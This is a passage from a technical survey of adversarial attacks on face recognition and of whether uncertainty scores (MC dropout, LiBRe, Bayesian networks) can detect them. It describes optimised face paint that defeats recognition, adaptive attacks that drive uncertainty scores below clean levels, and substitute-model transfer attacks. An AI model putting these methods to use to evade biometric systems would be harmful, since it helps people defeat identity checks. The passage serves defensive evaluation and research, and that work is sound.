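Siddiqui and Rafi tested blurred, dark and low-resolution photographs but no adversarial ones. Their guarantee would not cover an attack, because it holds only if new photographs come from the same source as the ones used to set the constant, and an attacker deliberately chooses photographs that behave differently.

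### Painted, projected and invented faces

Apart from DeepFakes, the altered faces in the LiBRe and mutual-information experiments all came from gradient-based digital attacks with a fixed perturbation budget. The experiments did not include the warped shapes and edited attributes that FaceGuard tested, or the grids and altered bits used in the challenge. Their largest omission is attacks carried out in front of the camera.

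In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face paint that prevents recognition. A computer varies the width, angle and colours of simple stripes or chevrons to find a pattern that lowers the similarity a face network computes between photographs of the same person. The same pattern works for everyone, and painting it on takes five to ten minutes.

They painted 20 people, took 1,120 photographs and tested ten face networks on the photographs. The table shows how accurately the networks recognised two photographs as the same person.

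| Face paint | Average of ten networks | Least accurate network | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Random pattern | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Optimised stripes, restricted colours | 0.828 | 0.621 | 0.968 |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 0.802 | 0.487 | 0.972 |

The attack is much less reliable than a digital one. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the chevrons to existing photographs, average accuracy fell to 0.262, so the simulation greatly exaggerated the effect. Still, several participants reported that their own phones would not unlock while they wore an adversarial pattern.

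Such photographs are hard to reconcile with the theory that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural photographs, because a photograph of a painted face is taken with a camera. A network trained on few painted faces could still have high uncertainty about it. But its uncertainty could also be high for a football supporter with a flag painted on each cheek, so high uncertainty would not show that the image is adversarial.

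LiBRe's training on fine pixel noise is unlikely to help much here, because each painted stripe is at least a sixteenth of the image wide, or seven pixels in a 112-pixel crop. The random pattern would be a good control for testing any detector, because it looks much like the optimised patterns but leaves recognition mostly intact. A detector that flagged both kinds of pattern equally often would be responding to the paint itself, whether or not it disrupted recognition.

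Other physical attacks use printed glasses, stickers, make-up or a 3D-printed mask fitted to the wearer's face. ProjAttacker, which Kilany and Mahfouz also describe, projects a pattern of light onto the face and leaves nothing to find afterwards. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that it needs a projector and controlled lighting, which limits where it can work.

Some attackers generate a new face instead of altering a photograph, so there is no small alteration for a noise detector to find. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) create artificial faces that look unlike the target to a person but match the target in a face-recognition system. They use the structure of the embedding instead of a step-by-step search for each image. The closest examples in the uncertainty experiments are DeepFakes, but those were made to deceive people, so high uncertainty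 on them is weak evidence about faces built to match a particular embedding.

Many working systems also have an anti-spoofing model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) reports that these models already stop a substantial number of adversarial examples, and therefore attacks both models together. A second shared test, from the Face Anti-Spoofing Workshop (2025), requires one detector for both physical attacks, such as masks, and digital attacks, including adversarial examples. In a system that already has an anti-spoofing model, the practical value of an uncertainty score depends on how many attacks it catches that the anti-spoofing model misses, which none of the face experiments measured.

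## Attacks that also lower the uncertainty score

The attacks in the face experiments had one aim, to change whom the network recognised. Any change in the uncertainty score was a side effect. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to control the score as well. A successful impersonation then has to satisfy

$$D_f(x',x^r)<\delta\quad\text{and}\quad U(x')\le\tau,$$

with the altered image $x'$ still inside the perturbation budget. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack. Fewer images meet both conditions than meet the first alone, so it is harder than an ordinary attack. How much harder is a measure of the security that the detector adds.

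Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, a perfect-knowledge attacker has its weights and settings, and a limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and training method but has to develop attacks on a copy. LiBRe's face results all come from zero-knowledge attacks, which used gradients from the network under test but were not designed to lower its uncertainty. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) warns that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them, and recommends an adaptive test alongside the standard one.

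### Averaging helps the attacker too

An uncertainty score based on two or three dropout passes would be erratic, and the detector might accept a photograph on one attempt and reject it on the next. Designers therefore average over 20 or 30 weight samples. With 30 independent samples, the random error in the average is about 18% of the error in a single sample.

Each sample's output changes smoothly with the pixels, and variance and mutual information are smooth functions of those outputs. The uncertainty score therefore has a gradient, which an attacker can use to lower the score in the same way as the recognition loss. The attacker can't predict which units dropout will switch off at the gate, but if the score varies little from one set of draws to another, an image that scores low on the attacker's 30 draws will probably score low on the gate's 30 too.

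A designer could make the gradient unusable by adding a step whose output changes in jumps, such as image compression. Researchers test such defences by replacing the step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient, so the lack of a usable gradient is not good evidence of security.

### Defeating dropout uncertainty

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector, using 30 passes per image. On handwritten digits, it caught 96% of the images from two simple attacks and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of clean digits. It caught 75% of the digits and 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs altered by Carlini and Wagner's own stronger attack, which, like the simple ones, was not designed to evade the detector.

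The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to how they had combined two aims, fooling the classifier and lowering the uncertainty score. The score comes from class probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weighting of the two aims worked throughout the search. They then stopped targeting the score directly and looked for images that many different dropout samples would all assign to the same wrong class. When the samples agree, the variance is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

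A team that stopped after the first attempt could have reported that the detector catches most adaptive attacks. Failed attacks are therefore only weak evidence that a detector is robust, unless the testers tried hard to break it.

The detector did force the attacker to change the images more. On digits, the average $\ell_2$ distortion rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 1.1 across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 5 brightness levels. The face experiments allowed changes of 16 levels. Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

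Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, found a case where evading the uncertainty score required almost no extra distortion. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model that uses a distribution over functions instead of network weights. They chose it because its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input, whereas a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty is uneven and harder to optimise. For each attack, they searched for the smallest change that produced a wrong answer with confidence above 0.95 and uncertainty no higher than the original input's.

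The attack that also lowered uncertainty succeeded every time, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. When the classifier had to tell threes from eights, the average change was 0.030, compared with 0.029 for an attack that ignored uncertainty. For ones and nines, the average change was 0.053 for both attacks.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the same images to a Bayesian neural network, which misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, the network was usually more uncertain when it misclassified images made to fool an ordinary network. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two-class tasks with 750 training examples. For the neural network, they also show histograms without a detection rate. But the result shows that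 an attacker can prepare low-uncertainty images using a quite different kind of Bayesian model from the one under attack.

### LiBRe against an informed attacker

Deng and colleagues report their own adaptive test of LiBRe in the appendix. They added a second goal, lowering the uncertainty, to each of ten attacks on ImageNet photographs. The table compares the ROC-AUC for six of these attacks with and without the second goal.

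| Attack | Ordinary attack | Attack that also lowers uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| BIM | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| MIM | 0.996 | 0.163 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.985 | 0.036 |

For the other four adaptive attacks, the ROC-AUC was 0.199 with TIM, 0.221 with $\ell_2$ PGD, 0.254 with $\ell_2$ BIM, and 0.963 with $\ell_2$ FGSM. In total, seven multi-step attacks lowered the ROC-AUC to between 0.036 and 0.254.

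ROC-AUC values below one half again mean that the ranking is reversed. At 0.036, an attacked photograph looked more certain than a clean one in about 96% of pairs. These values also limit how many attacks a threshold can catch at a given false-alarm rate. If a threshold flags 1% of clean photographs, every attacked image above it has a higher uncertainty score than at least 99% of the clean ones, so the share of attacks it catches can be no more than the ROC-AUC divided by 0.99. That is under 4% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and at most 26% for the $\ell_2$ version of BIM, the easiest of the seven to detect.

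Flagging unusually low uncertainty instead would raise the detector's score from 0.036 to 0.964. But as with entropy, an attacker could stop lowering the uncertainty once it reached a value typical of clean photographs.

FGSM and its $\ell_2$ version take a single step, so they cannot correct the uncertainty after changing the image. DIM takes many steps, but it often computes the gradient on a randomly transformed copy, and lowering the copy's uncertainty may not lower the original image's. The detector scores high on these three attacks, but this offers little protection because an informed attacker would choose a different one.

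Deng and colleagues do not say how many of the adaptive images the network still misclassified. If lowering the uncertainty often made the attack fail, some of the images with low uncertainty no longer fooled the network. Carlini and Wagner's 98% success rate against dropout suggests that an attack can fool the network and lower the uncertainty at the same time, but this may not hold for LiBRe, which is a different detector.

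### Keeping the detector secret

Deng and colleagues accept that LiBRe "is likely to be defeated" by an attacker who has full access to it. They say it is powerful as long as attackers don't know how it works. They expect adversarial training to improve its detection of adaptive attacks, but leave this to future work.

Keeping the network and its detector secret is hard at a face-recognition gate. An attacker who is asked for another photograph can infer that something rejected the first one. If the network runs on a phone, every customer has a copy. An attacker who cannot get the model can train a substitute. Carlini and Wagner tested this against dropout uncertainty by training two networks on different subsets of the digits, attacking one with full knowledge of it, and trying the resulting images on the other. The attack worked 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when they allowed 15%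 more distortion.

They attribute this to the randomness of dropout. Even an attacker who has the weights doesn't know which units dropout will turn off, so the image has to work for nearly every random selection. An image that robust tends to work on a separately trained network too, so hiding the weights of a dropout detector adds little protection.

LiBRe might gain more from secrecy because its 20 copies are fixed. An attacker who has them can fit the image to those copies, but a separately trained LiBRe network might still give that image a high uncertainty score. LiBRe detected ordinary attacks computed on another network, but those attacks did not try to lower the uncertainty score. To test the secrecy defence, researchers could train two LiBRe networks, run the adaptive attack on one and measure detection on the other. Attackers could also train their own LiBRe network and run the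 adaptive attack on it, because the original code is in circulation and other teams have already trained LiBRe with it.

### Whether averaging can cancel the gradient

A well-known theoretical result appears to contradict the argument that averaging helps attackers. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that under ideal conditions the loss gradient averages out to zero:

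$$\mathbb E_{w\mid\mathcal D}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]=0 .$$

Without a gradient, FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. The proof goes in three steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every weight setting in the posterior fits the data perfectly. The loss is then constant along the image manifold, so its gradient can only point away from the manifold.
2. The data do not constrain the network away from the manifold. For any setting whose gradient points one way, another setting fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient.
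3. A prior that favours neither setting gives them equal posterior probability, so their gradients cancel.

Each network on its own can still be easy to attack. Uncertainty detection also relies on the premise that plausible networks agree on natural images and differ on other inputs.

Carbone and colleagues state that their proof requires the true posterior, unlimited data and an uninformative prior, though they expected considerable protection in realistic conditions too. The theorem also covers only the gradient at a natural image. PGD usually starts from a random point nearby and computes each later gradient at an already altered image, and the theorem does not establish that those gradients vanish.

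In their experiments on digits, Bayesian networks kept nearly all their accuracy under attack. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), also reported greater robustness to attacks that use no gradients. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind both papers and found a different reason for the vanished gradients. The networks' raw outputs were so large that rounding turned many gradients into exact zeros. The code also averaged the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, which weakens the attack. After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues obtained very different accuracies on the attacked digits.

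| Network and attack | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean-field Gaussian, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Mean-field Gaussian, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem. They argue that the experiments do not show its effect in real networks, and the corrected figures support their argument.

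### Attacks on accuracy alone can defeat detection

*Attacking Bayes* also tests detection directly. Feng and colleagues trained networks with four approximations to the posterior: HMC, MC dropout, a mean-field Gaussian, and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range for digits, 0.1 for small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

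One experiment compared FGSM and PGD, which attack only accuracy, with a two-stage attack called PGD+. The first 40 steps of PGD+ push the model toward a wrong answer, and the next 40 lower its uncertainty. Half the test images were clean and half were attacked. The uncertainty score was predictive entropy.

Feng and colleagues use average selective accuracy. The system discards the most uncertain images, from 0% to 99% of the set in one-point steps, and the network's accuracy on the remaining images is averaged over all the steps. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, random uncertainty scores give an average of 50%. Feng and colleagues calculate limits of 87.5% for perfect detection and 12.5% for a reversed ranking, but they treat the accuracy curve as a straight line. The exact limits are about 85% and 15%.

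| Posterior | Digits, PGD | Digits, PGD+ | Clothing, PGD | Clothing, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | not tested | not tested |
| MC dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Function-space | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

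Plain PGD pushed average precision well below the random level for every approximation except HMC. It did so without any term for uncertainty, as it had in the mutual-information experiment on CIFAR-10, so a detector can fail even against an attack that isn't designed to evade it. PGD+ lowered average precision further in nine of the eleven cases, though often only slightly.

HMC still beat random scoring on digits under both attacks, so Feng and colleagues go too far when they describe all the methods as failing. The digit result agrees with Gal and Smith's earlier finding that a nearly exact posterior stays uncertain on attacked digits. On clothing, HMC fell slightly below the random level. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody knows how a large one would behave. FGSM did not defeat detection for any of the methods.

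Predictive entropy is the score most likely to fall under a many-step attack, so one might hope for better from mutual information. The best early evidence for that hope was Smith and Gal's test on cats and dogs, and Feng and colleagues found serious errors in its code:

- The network adjusted itself to the statistics of each batch, and the clean, noisy and attacked photographs went through it in separate batches. The scores could therefore reflect the batch as well as the image.
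- The code cut the noisy photographs' brightness from a range of 0–255 to 0–1, which destroyed most of their content. Their uncertainty came out very low, and since they counted as clean, this made the detector look better.
- The attack software converted the outputs to probabilities a second time. With two classes, this turns a probability of 1 into 0.73, which weakens the attack.

After the corrections, neither entropy nor mutual information detected the attacked photographs better than chance. Smith and Gal's ROC-AUC values of 0.66 to 0.73 for mutual information under many-step attacks are therefore unreliable. Schweighofer and colleagues' deep-ensemble results come from separate experiments and still suggest an advantage for disagreement, but only when the attack targets a single ensemble member.

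Large networks can also have low uncertainty on attacked images. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets.

### Less room to move the uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues provide some evidence that adversarial training would help. They measure an uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce by altering one image within the budget. A small span leaves the attacker little control over the score.

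They also give a theoretical reason to expect smaller spans after adversarial training. Take a two-class problem in which the true probability of one class is $z$, and let $\beta$ measure how far an attacker can shift the prediction. Ordinary training leads the network to predict $z$. Adversarial training leads it to predict

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1),$$

which is closer to one half. If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the prediction drops to 0.74 and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573. Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker then has further to go to reach a given low value. Raising the entropy is harder too, because it peaks at the decision boundary and adversarial training makes the boundary harder to reach.

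The first half of this argument is weaker for a detector than it sounds. If clean images have higher entropy, the designer must also set the cut-off higher, so the attacker does not need to lower the entropy as far.

Researchers tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers with 150-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average entropy span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, excluding one model with unreliable gradients. These spans are about 15% to 40% of the maximum possible entropy for ten classes, 2.303. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, spans ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91.

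The clearest comparison with an undefended network comes from networks that label every pixel in a picture. The average span was 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, with a maximum of about 3.04. The networks also had different architectures, so training may not account for the whole difference.

Ledda and colleagues also ran a test closer to detection, in which they used entropy to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of unfamiliar classes, then altered the unfamiliar images to lower their entropy. With a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced ROC-AUC from 0.816–0.836 to 0.642–0.676 for five of six adversarially trained models, and from 0.840 to 0.348 for the sixth. Even the better models would therefore be poor detectors under attack. Ledda and colleagues note that undefended models do much worse, since a small budget can make a model more certain about unfamiliar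 images than about any familiar one.

All of these figures describe the entropy of a single network. Ledda and colleagues note that adversarially trained Bayesian models are hard to find, so their results do not show whether disagreement between weight samples would be equally hard to change. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) has begun to fill this gap by training Bayesian networks on simulated attacks and testing them against PGD+ and other attacks. It measures accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer.

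Two other results suggest that lowering uncertainty is not always easy. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.868 on clean images and 0.777 under a 100-step attack on accuracy. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found it easier to make familiar digits look uncertain than to make unfamiliar letters look certain, although stronger attacks achieved both.

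Adversarial training also lowers accuracy and adds computing time, which a detector is supposed to avoid. A LiBRe network trained this way would have to be compared with an adversarially trained face network that has no detector.

### What near-perfect detection would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any detector that works against all changes of size up to $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands all changes up to $\epsilon/2$, with no new training data. Detecting an attack on a face image is therefore nearly as hard as recognising the right person in spite of it.

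The construction takes an image that an attacker may have changed by up to $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always succeeds when the detector is sound on that image, because the clean original lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked image and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image first, that image is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked image, so it is at most $\epsilon$ from the original. A sound detector either rejects an image at that distance or labels it correctly, so the image it accepted has the correct label.

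The search would take far too long in practice. Tramèr argues that this hardly matters for judging a claim, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A claim of near-perfect detection at $\epsilon$ should therefore be as surprising as a claim of near-perfect robustness at $\epsilon/2$. A robust classifier can also be turned into a detector, though the detector rejects more clean images. Results for methods with mathematical guarantees fit the theory well. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed detector reached 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the best guaranteed classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

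Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One team claimed 75% accuracy with detection at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9, while the best classifier achieved 30% at half that distance. The same comparison for Feinman and colleagues' detector was closer, at 43% against 36%. Most of the teams had tested only fixed attacks.

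LiBRe is not among the 14. Tramèr left out detectors with only a single ROC-AUC, because it generally gives no useful limit on the errors, but a value very close to 1 does. If $e$ is the smallest sum of the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks at any threshold, then ROC-AUC can be no more than $1-e^2/2$, and so

$$e\le\sqrt{2\,(1-\text{ROC-AUC})}.$$

LiBRe's ordinary ROC-AUC of 0.984 on BIM gives $e\le0.18$. A standard 50-layer network classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. If BIM were the worst possible attack, LiBRe would then classify at least 58% of photographs correctly while rejecting or correctly labelling every altered version up to 16/255. That would imply a classifier with 58% accuracy at 8/255. The best figure in Tramèr's survey was 30% at 5/255, and the best ImageNet model that Ledda and colleagues list reaches 59.6% at 4/255. LiBRe's ordinary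 score was too good to hold against every attack, and its own adaptive test confirms that the score did not hold.

The proof concerns classifiers, but it should carry over to face verification, which is a two-class problem ("same person" or "different person") once the reference photograph is fixed. Near-perfect detection of every face attack at 16/255 would therefore imply a face matcher that withstands nearly every attack at 8/255. The theorem does not apply to face paint or stickers, because the area they cover is not the kind of distance the proof needs. It also does not rule out good detection of a limited set of attacks, which is all the face experiments measured.

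### No adaptive test of uncertainty on faces

No published adaptive attack appears to target an uncertainty score for faces. The closest tests involve other kinds of detector. In *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020), a detector that compares edited copies of an image caught over 80% of attacks aimed at both the detector and the face classifier, with false alarms on up to 20% of clean images. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, precision would be 0.4% if one photograph in 1,000 were an attack. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) describes a way to evade a detector that looks for runs of similar queries.

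LiBRe's ImageNet results are the best available guide to how these attacks would perform on faces, because the uncertainty score and perturbation budget were the same for both. A 112 by 112 face crop gives the attacker fewer pixels to change than a typical ImageNet input.

MC dropout's strong scores on face images may be the least reliable, because the attacks in the nine-attack experiment did not account for its randomness. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout succeeded by taking that randomness into account.
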